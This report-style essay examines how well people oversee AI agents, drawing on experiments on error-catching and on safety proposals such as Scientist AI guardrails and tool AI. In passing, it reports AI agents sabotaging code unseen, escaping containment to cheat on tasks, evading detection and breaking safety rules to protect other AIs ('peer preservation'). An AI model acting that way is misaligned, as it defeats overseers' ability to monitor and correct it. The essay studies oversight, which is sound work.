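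Developers' admissions that they approve requests unread are more informative than their assurances that they review carefully. If a developer approves 40% of requests unread, and those are as likely to be wrong as the rest, she can catch at most 60% of the errors. Her assurance that she reads the others carefully doesn't guarantee that she catches any minimum share. We can't calculate even the maximum from the published figures, because they count people who sometimes approve without looking, not the requests they approve that way. Half of the respondents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* admitted that they sometimes accepted code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, but we don't know how much code that was or how much of it was wrong.

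Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files, so they had a known set against which to measure the reviewers' detection rate. But they were studying attention, told the reviewers that nobody would assess their performance, and didn't count how many of the faults anyone caught.

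## Experiments that vary the human part

Researchers have to remove the person, or change what the person can see or do, and compare the results to find out what the person adds. Suppose the shop's developer reads and approves a repair, and customers then pay the right tax. The log shows her approval and a survey would show her confidence, but neither shows whether the tax would have been right without her. An experimenter can run the same job with and without a person, or plant a mistake and count how many people catch it.

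### The same problems with and without a person

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) followed Hutchins in treating the person and the AI together as the unit of analysis. They recruited 45 students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each participant attempted four programming problems, two with GitHub Copilot and two without AI, with an hour for each. Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4, also attempted 450 versions of the problems on its own. An attempt passed only if the code passed every hidden test, including tests of speed and memory.

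| Who did the work | Attempts passed | Share passed | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 17 of 90 | 18.9% | 33.5% |
| AI alone | 3 of 450 | 0.7% | 19.2% |
| AI, with a researcher restoring the process when it broke down | 13 of 450 | 2.9% | 30.1% |
| Person and AI | 28 of 90 | 31.1% | 50.3% |

The researcher in the third row gave no help with the problem itself, which comes close to replacing the person with someone who accepts every proposal. The AI's pass rate rose by about two percentage points with the researcher, compared with 30 with the participants.

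That gap is weak evidence about ordinary programming, because Luo and colleagues chose problems that AI could rarely solve. They kept a type of problem only if their baseline model solved at most 5% of a trial batch and each of the other leading models solved at most 10%. They also added tedious work to slow down people without AI. The models date from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues acknowledged that better agents might solve some of the problems alone.

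The logs of what people did are more informative. In one problem, the program had to remove matching pairs from a grid, after which the remaining pieces fell into the gaps. The instructions didn't explain what happens when a column empties. They referred to an old script, which contained the rule but used a search far too slow for the real data. The agent at first copied the slow search and missed the rule. The participant told it to drop the search and remove any pair it found until none remained. That was still too slow, because the program rescanned the whole grid after every move. The agent suggested rechecking only the rows and columns that had changed. The participant agreed, and the agent wrote about 200 lines of code. The participant found most of the remaining bugs, and the agent fixed them.

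Luo and colleagues saw this pattern in successful work on medium and hard problems, especially among stronger participants. The person resolved the ambiguity and set the direction, and the AI refined the approach and implemented it. On hard problems, people passed 2 of 30 attempts alone and 7 of 30 with AI. On easy problems, where people could often work out the requirements and write the code within the hour, AI raised the number of passes only from 11 to 13.

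The test scores fit this account. With a researcher keeping it running, the AI passed nearly as many individual tests as people working alone but solved far fewer whole problems. This could happen if the AI often wrote working code for a slightly different problem, although code that was correct but too slow would produce similar scores.

However, people didn't do all the planning. About half of the participants (23 of 45) said the AI had suggested a fundamentally different approach, as did 12 of the 15 best performers. The best performers may have been better at recognising a good suggestion, but they evidently didn't need to think of every plan themselves.

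Even with AI, people failed 62 of 90 attempts. Some accepted the AI's mistaken first reading of the problem, for example by adopting the slow search from the old script. Others had sound ideas but let the agent pursue a wrong approach for more than 40 of their 60 minutes before checking its work. In both cases the person didn't supply independent judgment when it was needed. Luo and colleagues didn't report how often each happened, so we can't tell how many of the failures a more attentive person would have prevented.

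### When a reviewer makes the result worse

The pairs in CentaurEval did better than either people or AI alone, which was not the usual result in earlier experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was small, with a Hedges' *g* of −0.23. This measure is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

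Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams of people and AI did better than people working without AI. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the result when it says that teams did worse than "either alone". Vaccaro and colleagues also found that working together helped when people were better at the task than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better.

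For example, suppose a reviewer fixes 40% of an AI's errors but also overturns 5% of its correct answers. These rates are the same in both rows below.

| AI's correct answers out of 1,000 | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 160 | 30 | 730 |
| 900 | 40 | 45 | 895 |

This reviewer lowers the average once the AI is wrong less than about 11% of the time. Gwern's account of chess teams describes the same reversal. A reviewer might still be worth having if the 40 errors caught are much worse than the 45 answers spoiled. That depends on which errors people catch, so later experiments in which people check the finished work of AI agents usefully add to the 2024 analysis.

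### Counting the errors people miss

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks each and a coding agent that edited the files directly. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed an automatic check, and in the remaining two it was wrong but passed. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it with their own examples or question the agent.

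Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which Dissanayake and colleagues had a usable result, an error-catching rate of 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident after missing a defect as after fixing one.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The results partly support Anthropic's finding that people with more expertise get better results from Claude Code. They also avoid one weakness of Anthropic's study, because Dissanayake and colleagues knew which code was wrong.

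Whether a defect was fixed depended at least as much on the task as on the person. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. Of the 35 participants with two usable results, six fixed both defects, 16 fixed one and 13 fixed neither. If every participant had the same 39% chance of fixing each defect, we would expect about five to fix both, 17 to fix one and 13 to fix neither. Two defects per person are too few to rule out real differences between people, but we have no reason from these results to sort reviewers into careful and careless ones. It may be more useful to ask which errors a reviewer has the means to notice.

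Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This suggests that any extra caution after a visible failure wears off quickly. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and the average fix rate was almost the same after a visible failure as before one.

Participants who fixed a defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, 62% compared with 43% for those who missed it. Some were probably reading or thinking, and usage records that count prompts and interruptions would not capture this kind of oversight. Successful tasks averaged 10.8 minutes rather than 5.8, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing what people had found.

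One self-report was useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking almost a full point more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they succeeded. Comparing ratings between people revealed little, because people use the scale differently, but this is the comparison surveys mostly make. Asking the same developer about two particular reviews could work better than asking whether she is generally careful.

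People do worse when an agent deliberately hides its changes. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Explicit warnings from a monitoring system seem to have helped a good deal, but 56% of the developers who received them still accepted the malicious code.

### Explanations that reassure

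If people miss errors because an agent's work is hard to follow, a better display should help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried this with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, in three studies of 12 people each. All the participants worked at a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed, without being asked to, that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

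The second study compared ways to summarise what an agent had done. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between the formats, which may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable, and an agent can follow sensible steps and still make a mistake in one of them.

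For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed requirements and assumptions and linked each one to the evidence. Each participant judged four finished answers with the new interface and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
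| Good answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts follow from the published percentages and averages. The new interface slightly improved overall accuracy (*g* = 0.18), but only because people stopped rejecting good answers. They caught as many errors as before, a little faster, but were much more confident about the ones they missed (*g* = 0.85). With so few people, both effects are very uncertain.

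The interface took its information from the agent's own account, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick next to it. This fits the prediction that an AI's explanation helps people catch errors less than an independently worked answer does, but it tests only half of that prediction, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't give anyone such an answer. Participants could use the web freely, and many worked out the answer themselves, which may also have narrowed the difference between the two displays.

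Long and colleagues found a similar limit when people supervise several coding agents at once. They gave 16 developers a planning tool, a log and a dashboard showing which agents needed attention. The developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at their busiest, but they didn't report significantly more control or more success in redirecting the agents. It helps to know that an agent is waiting for an answer, but the developer still has to understand the code well enough to give one.

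People may also stop reading before the details appear. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. All four paid close attention during planning, and three carefully reread the conversation. While the agent worked, two looked around the room. At the end, the engineers mostly checked whether the spreadsheet was right. None could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first one did.

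Catalan and colleagues interpreted this as a decline in engagement. The pattern matches Claude Code's records, in which people reject plans far more often than single requests. But this was a formative study of four people with no comparison group, and counting functions is a poor test of oversight. An engineer who compares the finished spreadsheet with a correct one may learn more than an engineer who can describe every function. However, a correct result on one spreadsheet doesn't show what the script will do with an unusual file, and only half the engineers felt confident that it would handle one.

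### Wrong answers from a tool

The AI in these experiments mostly acted for people. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied a chatbot much closer to Karnofsky's tool. It gave an answer and a short explanation, and the person typed the final answer. Their three experiments and a small additional online sample included 1,372 people in total.

Participants solved seven problems that tend to tempt people into a particular wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Shaw and Nave secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. Participants could ignore the chatbot.

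In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and 238 had access to the chatbot, which they consulted on just over half of the problems.

| | Answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| Chatbot set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although it was wrong about half the time.

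Shaw and Nave called this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot led people astray, because many would have given the same wrong answer anyway. Random assignment allows a better estimate. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all the problems, and people consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of them. If the chatbot affected only people who consulted it, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 14.3 / 0.528 = 27 points, which is still a large effect. Shaw and Nave also inferred surrender from the answer, so they would count someone who thought hard and found the explanation persuasive.

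Relying on the chatbot could be reasonable, because people working alone got most of the problems wrong. At the accuracies in the table, access to it would help on average if it was right more than about 36% of the time. But its users barely distinguished good advice from bad. They followed correct answers 92.7% of the time, only 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

In another experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other half. But when the advice was wrong, they still answered only 45.5% of the problems correctly, below the 64.2% they managed on a problem without AI. Because they got the money and the feedback together, we can't tell which led them to reject more wrong advice.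 Giving people only 30 seconds per problem made them less accurate but didn't clearly change how selectively they followed the chatbot.

These results count against the idea that people will notice a mistake because they have to carry out the advice themselves. Shaw and Nave's participants typed every answer and still accepted most of the wrong ones, though the study had no comparison group that approved the same advice with a keypress. Rebuilding part of a program also takes much more work than typing a number, and might give a person more chances to see that something is wrong.

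### What people learn while the AI helps

Programming skill helped people catch errors in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, so it matters whether people still acquire that skill when AI does much of the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether they do by randomly choosing which developers could use an AI assistant while learning an unfamiliar library of ready-made code.

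The 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, had used Python at least weekly for over a year. According to Anthropic's account of the trial, they did a warm-up, used the library to write two features and then took a quiz. Engineer's Codex, a software blog, reports the paper's finding that the 26 people with a chat assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than the 26 who had only documentation and web search, a fairly large effect of 0.74 standard deviations. The assistant group finished in about 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. The assistant group fell furthest behind on debugging questions, which test the skill they would need to find an AI's mistakes.

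How people used the assistant seemed to affect how much they learned. Those who asked for explanations, or asked conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, showed a better grasp of the library. But Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned only access to AI, not the way people used it, so the more curious participants may have learned more under any conditions.

The trial gives a reason to doubt that people can hand over the coding and rely on practice with the agent to teach them how to check it. Even combined with the error-catching rates of beginners (17%) and advanced programmers (57%), it doesn't show that heavy AI users will never become good reviewers. A quiz straight after one short exercise can't show what people know after a year, and a developer who uses AI may work with many more libraries in that time.

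Restricting AI to a chat window wouldn't remove this problem. The assistant in the trial was a chatbot, and the people who used it still learned less.

### Must planning stay human?

Developers mostly want to keep planning decisions, and in Claude Code people make about 70% of them. But a preference for human planning doesn't show that people plan better than AI. To test that, an experimenter has to vary who does the planning and keep the execution the same.

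Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) varied the planner in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. The planner, a person or a model, designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding agent ran the experiments in every case. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. If the best expert attempt used 230 hours of computing, the model would need about 100 to do as well.

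This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the growth was steady, models matched the best of the experts only about three and a half months before they reached 2.3 times that level. The models of July 2025 nearly always failed to solve CentaurEval's problems, but those failures are therefore weak evidence that later models need a person to choose their approach.

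Epoch AI, a research group, got less favourable results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

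The two results are compatible if planning includes several skills. In TasteVal, someone had already chosen the research tasks and decided how to measure success. The model had to choose the next experiment and learn from the results. Epoch AI's staff were also judging whether the work had found something worth reporting and was good enough to publish. A model that stops after its first attempt is likely to do worse on work like this, where no test result shows that more is needed. METR's staff had a similar experience with evaluations that models designed.

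The ability to choose which research is worth doing is harder to measure, because experts disagree. Anthropic built another benchmark, TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, the model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time at its highest effort setting, and guessing would score 50%. Even a score of 77% would show only that a model shared these researchers' preferences, and the researchers could be wrong about which work will prove useful.

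On present evidence, people don't need to make every planning decision. Once they have set a goal and a reliable way to measure progress, an AI can often choose the approach better than they can. The case for keeping people involved is stronger for deciding what the goal is and whether the result meets it, especially because models tend to favor their own output. A model that judges its own plan may approve it over a better one.

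### From an hour in the lab to ordinary work

The people in these experiments may have been more alert than they would be at work. Four of the six tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study contained a defect, and half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study were wrong. Someone whose agent has been right 50 times in a row has less reason to look closely. CentaurEval's participants also worked unusually closely with the AI. They averaged 57 to 70 exchanges per problem, depending on difficulty, while a typical Claude Code session has about four turns.

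In other ways the experiments were harder than ordinary work. Participants often checked unfamiliar material for someone else's purposes, with little to lose if they were wrong. Developers usually know their own programs, can ask colleagues and can come back to a problem the next day. Participants caught more errors when Shaw and Nave gave them incentives, so professional responsibility might help too. But developers say in surveys that they read less when a deadline is close.

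The biggest uncertainty is how well people catch errors in longer jobs. Dhanorkar and colleagues called for research on how people oversee such jobs, but none of the error-catching tests described here covers a task that would take a skilled person a day or more. Someone reviewing that much work has far more to read, and later changes may already depend on an early mistake.

The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply in other settings. Dissanayake and colleagues measured the 39% error-catching rate with 36 people, six tasks and defects they had planted. The finding of misplaced confidence is more robust because it appeared among programmers reviewing code, office workers checking web research and members of the public solving puzzles. None of these experiments ran long enough for an error to come to light by itself. The shop learned of its original mistake when a customer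 complained about one cent, but participants in the experiments had no customers who could report errors.

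## Safety proposals that keep AI a tool

Some mistakes by very capable AI might be impossible to undo, so several researchers want people to be able to stop them beforehand. They all want AI to remain a tool, or something close to one, but they would restrict different things. Some would limit a system's abilities or remove its goals, while others care more about how people divide the work with AI and supervise it.

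### Limits on the system

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, that nobody should build AI that combines high autonomy, generality and capability. He defines Tool AI as any AI that doesn't combine all three. An auction bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo is superhuman but only plays Go. Systems with two of the three features are more useful than those with one, but need much more careful management. Aguirre compares tools to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, and doesn't claim that they are safe.

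Aguirre wants people to be closely involved in what these systems do and to keep the key decisions. When a system acts alone, its developer should state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify the figure. Even a very small probability can matter, because AI systems act so often. If a million people each have an agent that takes 100 actions a day, and each agent oversteps once in a million actions, about 100 agents will overstep every day.

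His best argument is that people could still build AGI once they knew how to do it safely, whereas a disaster might leave no second chance. Aguirre accepts that cures would arrive later than with AGI and calls this "a real cost". But the world already has physicists and medical researchers, and better tools would speed up their work. The Foresight Institute has published a scenario of a future in which AI remains a tool, based partly on interviews with experts, and Aguirre was one of the contributors.

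The plan's main weakness is that autonomy is so easy to add. A rule that allows general and capable models only as advisers fails if someone writes a short program that runs the model in a loop. Aguirre would also cap the computing power behind AI, which addresses this weakness because a loop around a less capable model is less dangerous. But then much of the plan's safety comes from the caps, and less from people making the decisions.

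People would probably make some of those decisions, since developers want to keep doing the planning themselves and mostly do so in Claude Code. There is weaker evidence that people would notice a key decision hidden in the execution, such as a rounding command.

Max Tegmark, another co-founder of the institute, defines tool AI more simply as AI that people can control. Companies would have to demonstrate this control with a quantitative guarantee before releasing a system, much as drug and aircraft makers must show that their products are safe. One critic objected that an agent working entirely on its own could then count as a tool, although most people take the word to mean something that does only what they directly ask. The advice to build tool AI would then mean little more than "build AI safely". Another critic pointed out that even a well-behaved assistant could write catastrophically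 dangerous code for anyone who asked.

Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would forbid unrestricted assistants but allow more limited ones, and that governments already control who may use plastic explosives. His reply addresses misuse better than the definition. A system could meet his standard even if people made none of the decisions, so evidence about inattentive reviewers doesn't count against him. But a guarantee covers only what somebody has specified. A proof might establish that the shop's agent can't delete invoices, but it couldn't establish that the agent charges the right tax until somebody had written down the rule for half cents, so people would still have to make that planning decision, only earlier.

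### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

Considering several theories guards against overconfidence. Suppose the shop's coding agent is about to delete a folder called "old". There is a 90% chance that the folder holds spare copies, in which case deleting it has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. There is a 10% chance that it holds the only copies, in which case the chance of harm is 95%. The overall probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 9.6%. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate 0.1%.

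Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses. Scientists could ask the system to help design experiments, and AI researchers could use it to build more capable AI more safely. It could also serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action will do harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

These uses leave people with different decisions. A scientist who reads a prediction still chooses what to do. With a guardrail, people decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, and the machine checks each action against those limits. That may be an improvement, given how many errors human reviewers miss. But people could set the limits carelessly, as many Claude Code users did when they wrote overly broad permission rules.

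The case for a supervisor without goals has become stronger since 2025. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. *AI Safety* (2026) mentions "peer preservation", in which models break safety rules to protect other AIs. A supervisor with that tendency might let through the actions it was supposed to block.

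Bengio and colleagues also address Yudkowsky's worry about forecasts that come true because people believe them. The system could predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. An election forecast made this way can't be chosen for its effect on voters, though it may turn out wrong if voters read it.

Much of the later theory concerns "consequence-invariant" training, which roughly means that training shouldn't favour one predictor over another merely because of what their predictions would cause when used. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) illustrates the idea with a position on a line. To steer towards 5, a system has to push right from every position below 5, including 3 and −3. But a predictor that treats left and right alike must do the opposite at −3 of what it does at 3. If it pushes right at 3, it pushes left at −3, so it can't steer towards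 5 from every position. The symmetry alone would still let it steer towards 0.

A real predictor will almost certainly lack this symmetry before training, and lopsided errors can break it afterwards. *Safety from Honesty* therefore imposes the requirement on the training process rather than on the predictor itself.

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported on its formal safety case in July. In September, Fortin's *ALL IN 2026* (2026) reported that Canada and Germany would provide up to $300 million. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. Testing with real agents and users therefore lags well behind the theory.

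The main objection is that someone could still connect the predictor to Tallinn's "master" program and make it an agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second copy of the predictor to withhold predictions likely to influence the world unethically. This could stop people who use the system through its owner, but not someone who steals the model and runs it without the second copy, so Scientist AI also needs ordinary security even if its predictions are honest.

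### Services and cyborgs

Drexler proposes keeping people in charge by dividing the work among many AI services instead of giving it to one general agent. Each service would do a limited task with limited time and resources. Some would propose plans, others would criticise them, and people would choose the goals and decide which plans to adopt. A society could then have very capable AI without any single system that pursues broad goals over a long period.

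Drexler also argued that good advice doesn't have to be manipulative. Suppose a user has a 40% chance of accepting a plan worth 100 and a 90% chance of accepting one worth 60. A system that scores plans by their expected result will rank the second higher, at 54 (0.9 × 60) against 40 (0.4 × 100). It can also raise a plan's score by making its advice more persuasive. A system that scores each plan as though the user had already accepted it will rank the first higher, and persuasion won't change the scores. Developers don't fully follow this principle, since they train chatbots partly on ratings of how much people like their answers.

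Developers have since combined many such services in a single model, which is an obvious objection to Drexler's proposal. His defenders can reply that a general model may still work as a set of services if each run has a narrow task, a time limit and access to only a few files. Wentworth's argument about tool-like parts implies that whether the whole remains a tool then depends on how the runs fit together. People would probably choose between plans, since Claude Code users often reject them, but nobody has shown that they usually reject the right ones.

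Cyborgism, which a group of alignment researchers proposed in 2023, involves people much more closely. Its proponents wanted to speed up alignment research by strengthening people's own thinking instead of delegating to AI research assistants. They preferred language models trained only to continue text, because these have no steady goals. Only the person is supposed to direct the work. In a program called Loom, the model writes several continuations of a passage, and the person chooses one, edits it or goes back to an earlier branch.

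We can compare this with approving commands by measuring how much information the person's choices carry. Someone who is equally likely to pick any of 12 continuations supplies log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, with each choice. The answer to a permission request that people approve 93% of the time carries about 0.37 bits:

−0.93 log₂ 0.93 − 0.07 log₂ 0.07 ≈ 0.37

Each choice in Loom can therefore shape the result about ten times as much as each approval does. This calculation is original to this report. It doesn't show that the choices are good, since someone picking at random would supply just as many bits.

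Critics doubted that the person is the only one steering. One proponent got a manual for a Loom-like program from a story the model was writing, and had planned neither the manual nor its setting. A sympathetic commenter concluded that the claim that only the person steers captured something important but was false unless qualified. Another objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether people remain in control of a cyborg they have become part of. One supporter agreed that this problem was critical and suggested a clean, well-understood interface between person and model, which would at least record which branches the model offered and which the person chose.

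CentaurEval's participants showed that people can work this closely with AI, but most Claude Code users would have to want to work quite differently from how they do now. The proponents also expected a strong temptation to record the choices people made as successful cyborgs and train an agent to make those choices instead.

### Treating AI as normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of. They don't think this requires a technical breakthrough or drastic new laws. In their view, AI is a tool if people and organisations hold the power, even if the software acts for long periods on its own.

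People's main jobs would be to specify what they want and oversee the results. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose having someone approve every action, because they expect that person to start approving actions without checking them or the company to lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer to limit each system's access to what its task requires, make actions reversible, monitor for unusual behaviour and audit the work. Developers in surveys set similar conditions for giving agents more autonomy.

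They expect companies to be tempted to automate whole jobs, but think the resulting failures will discourage it. Their example is self-driving cars, where the companies with better safety records have also done better commercially. They contrast this with social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. When a coding agent deletes a database, everyone can see what happened, as with a car crash. Market pressure may do little about an agent that collects a cent too little, because that harm is hard to trace, as it is with social media.

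*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more basic problem by discussing an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI oracles. The executives would keep their formal power while the AI made the judgments. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show whether the essay is wrong.

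Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system would have to prove itself on minor decisions before anyone trusted it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would never be trusted with important decisions. They recognise that a model may behave well during testing and badly afterwards, but call this an engineering problem. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

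That seems too confident. If an oracle has been right about 50 ordinary decisions, an executive has good reason to trust it on the next ordinary one. But the executive has also had less practice at disagreeing with it, and may need to when something unusual comes up.

### Two failures that a ban on action would miss

A law requiring a person to carry out every step an AI recommends would still allow the executive who follows an oracle and the extended "zombies" that Hernández-Orallo and Vold warned about. Judging by Shaw and Nave's experiments, having to carry out the advice by hand might not make people much more critical of it. If a thousand managers consult the same model about prices, they may all make the same mistake, even though a person made each decision.

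A harmful plan can also consist of steps that look harmless on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who uses AI to find employees' public profiles, pick targets and write persuasive emails. Marketing departments do all of these things. The harm comes from the combination, which only the attacker knows about.

Nobody needs to intend any harm. Suppose the shop's developer accepts three suggestions from a chatbot over a month:

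1. Show prices with tax included, which makes $1.10 and $1.30 into $1.155 and $1.365.
2. Round them to the nearest five cents, so that they look tidy. They become $1.15 and $1.35.
3. Remove the tax line from receipts, because customers can already see the full price.

The order from the original complaint now costs $3.85 instead of $3.89. The shop collects 15 cents above its untaxed prices but owes 19 cents in tax, and customers can no longer tell from the receipt. Each suggestion seemed to affect only the display, and a person made every change.

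A guardrail can have the same problem if it judges actions individually. If it blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm, it will still allow an agent to take 100 actions that each have a 0.5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one action does harm is 1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 39%. Someone has to set a risk limit for the whole job as well as for each step.

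### What such a ban still secures

The ban would still slow the rate of action. If a person needs 30 seconds to carry out each recommendation, a faulty rule can affect at most 120 cases in the hour before someone discovers it. An agent that acts once a second could affect 3,600. The delay helps even if the person never thinks about the recommendations, because it gives somebody else time to notice the problem. Knight Capital, the trading firm Gwern mentioned, would have benefited from such a limit.

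Keeping AI a tool would also make it easier to find out what happened, since investigators could identify a person who acted and ask what the AI had advised. But they could reconstruct the advice only if someone had saved it, and few developers keep such logs, so lawmakers would need to require them explicitly.

Most importantly, a person could refuse any step. People who miss subtle errors may still refuse an instruction to disable a safety system. Developers say they check requests to delete things more carefully, which suggests that they adjust to obvious danger. If a harmful plan needs 20 people and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%. These figures are invented, and the chance would be far lower if each person saw only a harmless-looking part of the plan, but an agent that could carry out all 20 steps alone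 would face no refusals.

### Assistants that choose their own tasks

In all the cases so far, a person at least started the work. OpenAI's Dots, which are assistants inside ChatGPT, can start it themselves. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2, 2026, having previously required a $100 plan.

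Some of this work is ordinary delegation. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, writes that a user can give a dot a standing assignment to watch an internet bill, and it will report a price rise and look for a better deal after the user has closed the app. Here the user still decides that the bill deserves attention. But OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks whether the shop matches prices and starts a refund request once the user approves.

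Approval works well here because the user can easily judge whether they want $300 back. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes Wallet, a feature that also lets subscribers in the US approve purchases. But the dot had already made a planning decision when it looked into the television rather than, say, an insurance policy about to lapse. Suppose 50 things in a month deserve the user's attention and the dot raises 10. The user could judge all 10 perfectly and still know nothing about the other 40. Neither the approval rate nor the error-catching rate would include those 40, because both count only what the AI proposes.

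When an assistant chooses which tasks to do, it sometimes also decides what the user will do. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a test by the journalist Casey Newton, whose agent drafted an email to a lawyer, found a lease to help complete an insurance form and declined a radio interview that clashed with his schedule. Newton could still decide whether to send the email, but declining the interview assumed that his existing appointment mattered more, and the agent couldn't tell from his calendar whether he would have moved it.

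The same article reports that Meta plans to fund its rival assistant, Muse, by taking a cut of transactions. That would give Meta a financial reason to have Muse suggest errands that end in a purchase. A user might approve every errand and never learn which free alternatives Muse could have suggested.

The proposals would classify such an assistant quite differently. The classifications here apply each proposal's own terms and do not come from its supporters.

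| Proposal | Would it accept a dot? | Who may choose the tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's triple overlap | Only if its capability stays limited | The user, if the choice counts as a key decision |
| Tegmark's controllable AI | Yes, with a quantitative guarantee | Either |
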